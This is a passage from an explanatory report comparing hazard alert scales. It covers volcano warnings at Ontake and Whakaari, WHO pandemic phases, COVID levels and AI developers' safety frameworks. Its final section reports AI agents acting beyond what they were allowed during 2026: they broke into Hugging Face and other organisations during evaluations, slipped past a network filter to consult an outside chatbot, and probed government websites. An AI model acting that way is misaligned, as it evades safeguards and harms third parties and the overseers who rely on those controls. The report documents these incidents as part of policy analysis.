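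The island's owners held it through a company, Whakaari Management Limited, which went to trial on two charges. Awasthi's *Judge says Whakaari eruption should have been 'no surprise'* reports that the judge found the company guilty on one charge and dismissed the other, which concerned the safety of its own workers. SBS News' *'Astonishing failures': Whakaari Management found guilty in White Island eruption case* quotes the judge's criticism of safety audits that had failed despite "obvious risks".

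The High Court later quashed the conviction and the multimillion-dollar payments that came with it, which left victims likely to receive less, according to McKay in *Whakaari*. The main question in the appeal was whether a landowner that licensed access to the island controlled the workplace where the tours took place. The ruling narrows who had a duty to keep visitors safe, but the court did not find that landing at level 2 was reasonable.

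Coroner Marcus Elliott is also holding an inquest into the deaths. SunLive's *Whakaari eruption coronial inquest to begin* explains that he can make findings and recommendations but cannot decide who is liable. The first phase, from October to November 2025, dealt with the emergency and medical response, according to RNZ's *Findings from first phase of Whakaari inquest 'valuable', but questions remain* (2025). A second phase, planned for 2026, will cover the period before the eruption, including the oversight of tours. How operators used the alert level falls within that phase.

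The Japanese families sued over the alert level because the agency that set it in effect also decided whether the crater area stayed open. The New Zealand cases against Inflite and the owners were about who had to keep visitors safe, whatever the level was.

### Was there enough warning for any scale to help?

Perhaps neither scale was to blame. Ontake's eruption was a blast of steam, and the clear warning signs, tremor and tilting ground, began only about ten minutes beforehand. Hikers at the summit never heard about them. Koizumi, Miyamura and colleagues record in *Eruption Notice* that the agency reported the eruption eight minutes after it began and issued a level 3 warning at 12:36, 44 minutes after it began. A committee choosing between five levels could not have cleared the summit in ten minutes. The agency has since added a separate eruption notice, meant to reach people on a mountain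 quickly so they can take shelter.

This explanation is right about forecasting the hour, and probably the day, but officials can keep people away from a crater without forecasting either. Ontake met the criterion of 50 earthquakes 17 days before the eruption. The families argued that officials should have raised the level by early on 12 September, which would have left 15 days to close the paths. The closure would have had to last until the eruption on the 27th, but the earthquakes died down after 11 September, and officials might well have reopened the summit before then. An automatic rule for raising a level therefore needs an equally firm rule for lowering it.

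The warning at Whakaari had been public for three weeks when the volcano erupted. A rule against landing at level 2 would have kept the tourists off the island without anyone having to predict the eruption. It would also have stopped tours, and the income operators earned from them, during every other period of heightened unrest, including those that ended without an eruption.

If some volcanoes erupt with little warning, that is also a reason not to be reassured by a low alert level. Suppose a crater has a 2% chance of erupting in a given month. Its observatory seldom raises false alarms, but it raises the level before only a fifth of eruptions, roughly the rate in Winson and colleagues' sample. If the level has not risen, the chance of an eruption is still about 1.6%. Whether a visit is worth the risk therefore depends almost entirely on the original 2%, and a visitor cannot learn that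 figure from "normal" or "moderate to heightened unrest".

Swapping the two scales might not have saved anyone. Under New Zealand's scale, the agency could have reported unrest at Ontake on 11 September, since describing earthquakes does not require predicting a disaster. But hikers would then have had to decide for themselves whether to climb, as the tour operators did at Whakaari. Under Japan's scale, level 2 would have closed the crater area at Whakaari. But an official would first have had to justify a warning, and might have hesitated for the same reasons as the staff in Tokyo.

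These two disasters cannot show which design fails more often. Both cases are known because people died, and a fair comparison would also need to count the many visits that ended safely at low alert levels and the closures that turned out to be unnecessary. The volcanoes, laws and visitors also differed. Most people on Ontake had walked up independently, while those on Whakaari had bought a tour from a company that decided whether to land.

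## Pandemic phases and COVID-19 alert levels, 2009 to 2025

Ontake and Whakaari erupted while their alert levels were low. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, had the opposite problem in June 2009, when it raised its alert for a new influenza virus to the highest of six phases, though most people who caught it recovered without medical treatment.

### Six phases designed around bird flu

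WHO published its first plan for an influenza pandemic, or worldwide epidemic, in 1999, two years after the first human cases of H5N1 bird flu in Hong Kong. The third version came out in April 2009, as a different virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", was spreading in Mexico and the United States. This version defined each phase by what the virus was doing and listed actions for that phase (WHO, 2009).

| Phase | What the virus is doing | What countries should do |
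|---|---|---|
| 1 | Circulating in animals, with no reported human infections | Write and rehearse national plans |
| 2 | Has infected people | As phase 1 |
| 3 | Causing scattered cases or small clusters in people | As phase 1 |
| 4 | Spreading between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Affected countries try to contain it; others get ready |
| 5 | Causing sustained community outbreaks in two countries of one WHO region | Affected countries carry out their plans; others prepare to do so at once |
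| 6 | Causing them in a second region as well | As phase 5 |

The scale was fused, since it both described the spread of a virus and told governments how to respond. But WHO's table listed the same actions for phases 5 and 6, so a move to phase 6 should have changed little for a country that already had the virus.

None of the six definitions includes how ill the virus makes people. Planners who had H5N1 in mind could overlook this, because that virus killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. If it began to spread easily, a wide outbreak would also be deadly. H1N1 spread easily, but few of the people it infected needed hospital care.

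WHO had considered grading severity too. The United States had a five-point index based on the share of patients who died, from under 0.1% to over 2%. At a consultation in 2008, WHO decided that no index fixed in advance would work worldwide, because health services and populations differ too much. It planned instead to describe severity separately, as mild, moderate or severe, once a pandemic had begun.

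Meanwhile, governments had built the phases into their own plans and contracts. WHO reviewed 119 national plans and found that 68% followed the phases in its 2005 guidance. Some governments had also signed advance contracts for vaccine that would take effect when WHO declared phase 6, so decisions outside WHO's control had made that declaration expensive.

### Six weeks at phase 5

WHO declared phase 5 on 29 April 2009. By 18 May, when its member states met for their annual assembly, laboratories had confirmed 129 cases in Japan, 103 in Spain and 102 in Britain, all outside the Americas, where the outbreak began. These cases made sustained community spread, which phase 6 required, plausible but did not prove it.

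Several governments asked WHO to delay declaring phase 6. Alan Johnson, the British health secretary, warned that the declaration could needlessly trigger costly and risky actions, such as switching factories from seasonal to pandemic vaccine, according to CBS News' *Nations Urge Caution Over Flu Response*. China and Japan also urged caution. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, replied that she would follow the members' instructions carefully, as CIDRAP's *WHO is urged to go slow on declaring pandemic* (2009) reported. CBS News concluded that WHO "bent to their wishes".

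On 11 June a committee of outside experts unanimously advised Chan to declare phase 6, and she did. She called the pandemic moderate in severity and said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms. Shortly before, her assistant director-general, Keiji Fukuda, had acknowledged to journalists that people would expect a higher phase to mean greater concern, but said it would mean only that the virus had spread more widely.

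### How the cost of a response affects a label

Suppose an official has to decide whether a virus meets the definition of phase 6, and thinks that the probability is q. Declaring the phase when the virus does not meet the definition does harm A. Failing to declare it when the virus does meet the definition does harm B. Declaring therefore has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and waiting has an expected cost of qB. Declaring is better when

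(1 − q)A < qB, that is, when q > A/(A + B).

If a mistaken declaration and a mistaken delay are equally harmful, the official should declare once the definition is more likely than not to be met. If governments then attach vaccine contracts and emergency plans to the phase, a mistaken declaration may become nine times as harmful as a mistaken delay, and the official should wait until q reaches 90%, even though the evidence about the virus is the same. An outsider who sees no change in phase cannot tell whether the official thinks phase 6 is unlikely or 85% likely.

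In 2009, the governments also worried that even a correct declaration might do harm, because their plans called for severe measures against a virus that was mild. If little is lost by withholding a correct declaration, B is close to zero and the required probability approaches 100%. John Mackenzie, who chaired the expert committee, described something like this when he said that Phase 6 had "a number of ramifications" and that "we really wanted to be absolutely certain before we jumped to that level".

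The consequences of raising an alert level can also affect how hard people look for evidence. The Washington Post reported that some experts suspected countries such as Britain and Spain of being reluctant to document community spread, because doing so would force WHO to declare a pandemic and they would get the blame for the alarm. This was only a suspicion, and a health service has other reasons to stop looking for every mild case.

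Governments at the assembly also argued that the phases should reflect severity as well as spread, and CIDRAP's *WHO may redefine pandemic alert phases* describes WHO considering the change a few days later. Governments should consider how dangerous a disease is before buying vaccine for a whole population, but that was a reason to stop tying purchases to the phase rather than to redefine it. Changing the definition mid-outbreak to avoid an inconvenient result would have made the phase useless as a description of spread.

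Mackenzie's account is the best evidence that concern about the consequences delayed the declaration, because he took part in the decision. Eight of the committee's 15 members and one adviser later answered questions about it. Some thought phase 6 was declared too late, and none thought it was declared too early. Nobody can say how many days the pressure added, because the evidence of spread was also improving during those weeks.

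### The charge of exaggeration and the Fineberg review

By the time the pandemic ended in August 2010, critics were instead accusing WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some said it had hurried to phase 6 to enrich vaccine manufacturers. The Council of Europe called for an investigation, and the *British Medical Journal* published an editorial about conflicts of interest.

WHO had given people reasons to suspect it. Until 4 May 2009 its website said that an influenza pandemic brings "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed the phrase that day without telling readers, five weeks before it declared a pandemic in which most patients had mild illness. It also kept the names of its expert committee's members secret until the emergency was over. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, though WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone.

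Harvey Fineberg chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's performance, and WHO published the committee's findings as *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). Chan had proposed the review herself, but the committee read internal documents and heard from critics, including the editor of the *British Medical Journal*. It found no evidence of malfeasance or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It also concluded that WHO had delayed phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to trigger contracts.

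The committee's answer on the disputed definition was more mixed. None of WHO's three plans required a pandemic to be severe. But the 1999 plan expected serious illness and death in at least one part of the population, and the 2005 plan listed severity as one factor that might affect the choice of phase. Only the 2009 plan clearly separated severity from spread. That separation followed long preparation, but a reader of the older plans could reasonably have thought that "pandemic" meant something deadly.

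The committee defended WHO against the charge of exaggeration by looking at what experts knew at the time. A study of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals up to 1 June 2009 found that 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. The victims were unusually young. These figures were alarming, but they left out everyone who recovered at home. By 11 May, WHO had also noted that the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people outside Mexico. Severity was still uncertain when countries had to order vaccine, and the first doses were not ready until late September.

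This is a good defence of buying vaccine early, because under the cost-loss rule a government may sensibly pay for protection against a severe pandemic even when the pandemic will probably be mild. It is a weaker defence of the scale, because a government that used the phase to decide how much to spend learned nothing from it about severity.

A separate severity rating would have been hard to produce. Mexico, for example, at first admitted every patient to hospital to control the spread, so its hospitalisation rate partly reflected that policy. The committee recommended using several indicators, stating their uncertainty, and practising on seasonal influenza every year. It criticised WHO for using "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, and for applying them both to individual patients and to the whole pandemic.

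The committee also found that countries had used the phases to plan, to describe the global situation and to trigger action, and it advised WHO to "disentangle" these uses. Some countries with no cases had acted because the global phase rose, while others already had outbreaks and thought the phase was raised late. One worldwide level could not be a good trigger for both groups. The committee suggested cutting the scale to three phases: baseline, alert and pandemic.

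### The 2013 revision

In 2013 WHO replaced its six numbered phases with four named ones: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. According to the new guidance, quoted in ASSET's *Pandemic (influenza)*, the global phases have been "clearly uncoupled" from decisions within countries. Each government should act on its own risk assessment. In its answers to questions about the change, WHO (2013) calls the global phase an "average" of the situation in all countries. During an alert, one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing for one.

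This made the phase a better estimate. WHO could now consider severity, and could raise the phase without implying that every health ministry should activate its emergency plan. A country with an early outbreak no longer had to wait for the rest of its region before acting.

But the revision also removed a common signal to act, and it relied on national assessments that many governments were poorly equipped to make. The Fineberg review had reported that, of the 128 states that answered a WHO questionnaire on their progress, as few as 10% said they had fully established the capacities for detecting and handling outbreaks that international rules required. A state with few laboratories could follow the old phases, but the new guidance gave it only a global average and left it to assess its own risk. Health ministers also lost a useful argument for getting money from reluctant finance ministries,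 because a higher phase no longer called for specific actions.

The revision did not remove the pressure on WHO. The same answers say that declaring a pandemic may still trigger regulatory actions and bring contracts into effect. WHO had separated the phase from national plans, but it could not stop governments or companies from writing the word "pandemic" into agreements, and as long as they do, someone will have money at stake in whether WHO uses it.

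### New Zealand's levels and Britain's

When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, governments needed scales for their own populations. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced four alert levels on 21 March. They were mainly posture levels. At level 4, the government told people to stay at home except for essential purposes, and each lower level allowed more work, travel and gathering. The country started at level 2, went to level 4 four days later and first reached level 1 on 8 June.

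The official table also described the risk at each level, from a contained disease at level 1 to one that was probably not contained at level 4. But the cabinet chose the level, and it considered the economy and the public's willingness to comply as well as health advice. In October 2021 the government began to relax Auckland's level 3 rules in steps, even though infections there were rising, because more people had been vaccinated and the government had given up trying to eliminate the virus.

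Britain's five levels described the epidemic. Level 2 meant that cases and transmission were low, level 3 that the virus was in general circulation, and level 4 that transmission was high or rising exponentially. Level 5 added a material risk that the virus would overwhelm health services. A new Joint Biosecurity Centre advised on the level, and the chief medical officers of the four nations agreed on any change. The governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast set restrictions separately from the alert level, much as British security practitioners set response levels separately from the terrorism threat level.

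When the prime minister, Boris Johnson, introduced the scale on 10 May 2020, he said that the level would show how strict social distancing had to be. In practice, England's restrictions were only loosely connected to the alert level.

| Date | UK alert level | Restrictions in England |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | Stayed at 4 | Non-essential shops reopened |
| 21 September 2020 | Rose from 3 to 4 | Johnson announced early closing for pubs the next day |
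| 5 November 2020 | Stayed at 4 | A second national lockdown began |
| 4 January 2021 | Rose from 4 to 5 | Johnson announced a third lockdown that evening |
| 10 May 2021 | Fell from 4 to 3 | Johnson confirmed that indoor dining would resume a week later |
| 19 July 2021 | Stayed at 3 | Most legal limits on social contact ended |

The level and the rules changed together in September 2020, January 2021 and May 2021. This does not show that the level caused the change in the rules, since ministers and medical officers were looking at the same data. On the other three dates, the rules changed and the level did not. The level was an estimate, so it did not have to change when the rules did. Reopening shops does not reduce transmission, so the medical officers had no reason to lower the level on 15 June 2020 because the shops had opened.

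The national alert level had no clear use for the public. Somebody in England who knew that the country was at level 4 could not work out from it whether shops were open. In October 2020 the government made the names harder to follow by introducing "local COVID alert levels" for areas of England, called medium, high and very high, which did determine the rules. Liverpool was at "very high" on the local scale while the whole country was at 4 on the national one. New Zealand had only one scale, and its level determined what people could do that day.

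### The pandemic emergency

WHO's strongest formal alarm in 2020 was the "public health emergency of international concern", created under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that came into force in 2007. WHO declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January. On 11 March its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic. Many people remember this as when WHO raised the alarm, although the word "pandemic" had no legal effect under the regulations.

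WHO's member states gave it one in June 2024, when they added a "pandemic emergency" to the regulations as a higher level of alarm. The amendments came into force on 19 September 2025, but not for states that had rejected them, among them the United States. A pandemic emergency is an international health emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
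- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The definition addresses the main complaint of 2009, because spread alone is no longer enough. On 11 June of that year, H1N1 clearly met the first condition, but WHO reported that hospitals in most countries were coping, so whether it met the second would have depended on how WHO's experts judged the risk that the situation would get worse. The words "high risk" also allow WHO to act before hospitals are full.

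The category is fused because the first three conditions estimate the hazard and the fourth is a judgement about the response. The hazard rating under the second condition also reflects some protective measures, since the same virus is more likely to overwhelm weak health systems than strong ones. The director-general makes the decision after hearing from an expert committee, as Chan did in 2009.

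A declaration does not impose lockdowns or border closures. WHO can recommend measures, but its recommendations are not binding. When WHO or another state asks, states must help one another and support the response WHO coordinates, as far as their laws and resources allow. This includes encouraging companies to make vaccines and other health products available fairly. These duties apply in any international health emergency, so the higher category adds little to them.

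Declaring a pandemic emergency may become more contentious. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it still needed further negotiation and ratification. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would provide a share of their vaccines during a pandemic emergency. Poorer countries would then have a strong reason to want an early declaration, while manufacturers with other customers waiting might prefer a late one.

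## AI developers' safety levels, 2023 to 2026

Unlike WHO, which declares health emergencies but does not sell vaccines, AI developers rate the danger of models they have built and want to sell. Since 2023 the largest developers have published scales for doing so. A high rating can delay a launch or oblige the company to spend more on security, so the company that makes the estimate also pays for the response.

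These scales are based on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a stated ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. A safeguard standard is the defined set of security and deployment measures that the developer then applies. The first published scale used the same names for both, although thresholds are used to estimate a model's abilities and standards describe the developer's posture.

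### One label for two things

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy graded models by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A table in the policy listed each level's dangerous abilities and required measures in the same row (Anthropic, 2023).

A chess program was at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) on Anthropic's scale. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that was too unreliable to use. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or could act on its own to a limited extent. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-3 also required security good enough that criminals and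 terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a working copy of it. Experts would have to test the model intensively before release.

The scale combined threat and readiness levels, and Anthropic knew that the label had two meanings. It explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" primarily meant a set of safety measures, but that it was "colloquially useful" to apply the label to a model whose abilities merited those measures. Anthropic used this second meaning in the policy when it classified Claude 2 as ASL-2.

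In the policy, Anthropic also pledged to pause developing more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not put the measures for the corresponding level in place in time. It left the higher levels undefined because nobody had built such systems, but promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

### Thresholds and safeguards separated

Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, split the scale in two. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "ASL" now meant "groups of technical and operational safeguards", whereas "it previously also referred to models". Separate Capability Thresholds would determine when the company had to strengthen its protections. Anthropic said the change let it match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model.

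Two thresholds in version 2.2 show the benefit, since a single label would have required the same measures for both. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then needs ASL-3 protection against both theft and misuse by customers. A model reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It then needs ASL-3 protection against theft and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

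The numbering was confusing. Anthropic named the weapons threshold CBRN-3 and the research threshold AI R&D-4, but AI R&D-4 required the security standard numbered 3.

The thresholds also applied to the danger a model posed before safeguards were added. Testers had to assume that someone might steal a model or trick it into misbehaving, so they tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A product could therefore be safe even though its model had crossed a threshold.

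Anthropic now had paired scales, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, controlled both. They decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to share their decisions with the board and an outside trust, and to tell the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2. In Britain, by contrast, the analysts who set the terrorism threat level do not have to pay for the resulting security measures.

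The new version also gave Anthropic more discretion. In 2023 a model would have met one definition of ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that tested its ability to act alone. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with an argument, based on the best tests available at the time, that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Japan's volcano agency did the opposite after the deaths on Ontake, removing the note that its criteria were only a guide. Anthropic had a fair reason, since tests of AI models go out of date much faster than earthquake counts, but outsiders could no longer check a decision against a number.

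The ability to act alone became a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would do more testing and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically apply the higher standard. This resembles WATCHCON in Korea, which calls mainly for closer observation.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Papale had made the same complaint about alert levels for volcanoes. A single number can't show that a model may be much better at biology than at running a computer network.

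### ASL-3 without a finding

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. Otherwise, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a long period, even while models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. The mapping rule therefore made activation precautionary, since a company with no evidence either way would respond as if it had found that the model had passed the threshold.

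Anthropic applied the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. It wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required those protections. Its previous model had not needed them, but it expected that one in the near future might. Acting early let the company develop and test the measures before they became necessary. It said it had ruled out a need for anything stronger and might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

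The measures included automated classifiers that monitored users' questions and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of information about weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on the flow of data out of the company's systems made it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. Anthropic described the extra computation required as moderate and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun this work because it thought its upcoming models were increasingly likely to meet the threshold.

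Reports of the announcement kept the word "precaution", but some changed its meaning. In *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025), RTTNews reported that the company had activated its "highest-tier safety protocol", although Opus 4 "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls". Anthropic had said that it did not know whether the controls were needed. The paraphrase makes them look more like a formality than a response to that doubt.

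Readers who followed the policy closely had trouble too. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Under the 2024 definition, no model could "reach" ASL-3, because the term referred only to safeguards. People still used the older meaning, much as Americans kept treating force protection conditions as threat ratings after the Pentagon renamed them.

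### What version 3.0 kept

Nine months later, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had passed the weapons threshold, and it rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, keeps ASLs only as names for the protections that existing models have. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models, so the policy now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. The levels are now a partial record of the company's posture and no longer cover future dangers.

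The capability thresholds remain but are no longer numbered. For each one, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself, Anthropic thinks the industry should have security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its internal work and outside review, but does not guarantee that it will reach that standard. The policy therefore contains a mapping rule that Anthropic has not committed to follow.

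| Policy | What an ASL refers to | When Anthropic must pause or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 (2023) | Mainly a set of measures, but also a model that merits them | When it cannot comply with the measures for the level |
| Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Measures only | When it cannot meet the required safeguards, though interim measures may be enough |
| Version 3.0 (2026) | Measures already in place for existing models | When it is well ahead, or when its competitors are demonstrably safe and it does not match them |

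GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the pledge to pause had lasted, in some form, through version 2.2. In that version, Anthropic had to stop training an equally or more capable model until it met the ASL-3 security standard. A footnote already allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without comparable safeguards.

Version 3.0 made Anthropic's commitment to delay development depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly accelerate research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. The policy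 does not require a delay if careless competitors are close behind.

Anthropic argued in the policy's introduction that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. When it announced the new version, Anthropic added that one company alone might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards in its earlier plans. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views on the change, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

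The argument about competitors is a reason to change the response, but it does not make any model less dangerous. Version 3.0 reflects this by requiring Anthropic to say when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models add just as much. Anthropic must also publish regular Risk Reports on the danger that remains after its safeguards. In principle, a reader can now learn the risk before safeguards from the thresholds and the risk after them from the reports.

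In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which it said was already true of version 3.0 (Anthropic (2026)). Every company has that freedom, and the 2023 pledge mattered because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has the appendices on ASLs and on competitors.

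### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical, and gave a model separate scores before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower. In April 2025 a revised framework kept only two levels, High and Critical, and defined them by what a model could do.

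A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at Critical could open up new routes. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one might find and exploit unknown flaws in many strongly defended systems without human help. Models at both levels need adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

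This is a threshold scale with a mapping rule, and OpenAI soon used it as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first launch it treated as High in that field (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026).

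The most serious case was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Until then, for more than three weeks, the public knew that OpenAI had taken precautions but had not reached a finding. OpenAI made the difference between a precaution and a finding clearer than Anthropic had with Opus 4, mainly because it later announced a finding.

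OpenAI began releasing the model two days after the designation. Only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The "Critical" level describes what the model could do without safeguards, so releasing a restricted version doesn't contradict the rating. A customer would need a second rating to know how dangerous that version is.

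Google DeepMind's scale separates an early warning from a finding that a model has reached a dangerous level. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. It also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests, which flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold in cybersecurity without reaching the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Outsiders could tell from this that the company was concerned but did not think the model had the dangerous ability yet. The alert still depends on the company's choice of tests, and it does not help when the results are too ambiguous to show whether a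 model has crossed a threshold.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and paused much more in September after further incidents. The table lists OpenAI's decisions about Astra's level alongside its decisions about training and release.

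| Date in 2026 | Astra's cyber level | Training and release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | It pauses Astra work that does not meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | No change | It announces a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No change | It restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | Critical | It says it will limit access to the full cyber capabilities |
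| 3 September | No change | It begins a limited release |
| By 25 September | No change | It pauses most other work on its most capable models |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date the largest run restarted, which was four days before the company raised Astra to Critical. Someone who used the pause as a guide would have concluded that the danger was falling shortly before the official estimate of it rose.

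That order may be consistent, because the framework allows work on a Critical model to continue under adequate safeguards, and OpenAI may have thought by 28 August that it had them. But no one could have predicted from the framework's levels when the pause would start or finish.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, so those models would not be allowed to operate other software. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traced the pause to an agent in training that got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) linked it to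 agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The levels were not built to measure incidents like these. Getting past a filter may reveal some skill, but both incidents mainly showed that a safeguard had failed and that a model had done something its operators had not authorised. A threshold that rates ability before safeguards can stay the same after such a failure. Astra was also already at Critical, the top of the scale, so OpenAI had no higher level to announce.

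Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. At both companies, the largest interruptions of 2026 came from events that their capability thresholds did not cover.

The thresholds still have some use. OpenAI's step of 7 August followed the framework fairly closely, since Critical capability requires safeguards during development and OpenAI stopped work that lacked them. The later pauses were also sensible, but they were discretionary decisions about posture. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company planned to revise its rules. The new rules could specify which incidents require a pause and what evidence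 is needed to end one.

Vague rules about pausing were common before these incidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, taken largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, often without making clear who would make the final decision. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a developer with a weak document may still act carefully, but an outsider cannot predict that from the document.

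### What precaution gains and what it hides

A developer has a strong case for acting before it has proof that a model is dangerous when protection is cheap compared with the harm. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The cost-loss ratio is 0.05%, so the developer should apply the safeguards if it thinks the chance that they will be needed is more than one in 2,000. No test of a new model can establish that the chance is lower than that. A company that waited for proof would also have to build its classifiers and security controls after the dangerous model existed, which Anthropic's experience suggests takes months.

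The low trigger also makes the safeguards a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, especially when the developer is cautious. The lorries leaving the warehouse in the flood example had the same problem. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that a developer applies the stronger standard to all of those and to a third of the rest. A model under that standard then has a 25% chance of being dangerous. If the developer is more cautious and applies the standard to every model, the chance falls to 10%, the same as for any new model, so observers learn nothing from seeing the standard applied.

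Anthropic came to regret this loss of information. It had hoped that when a model passed a threshold, it could show other companies and governments evidence of danger and persuade them to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but concluded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

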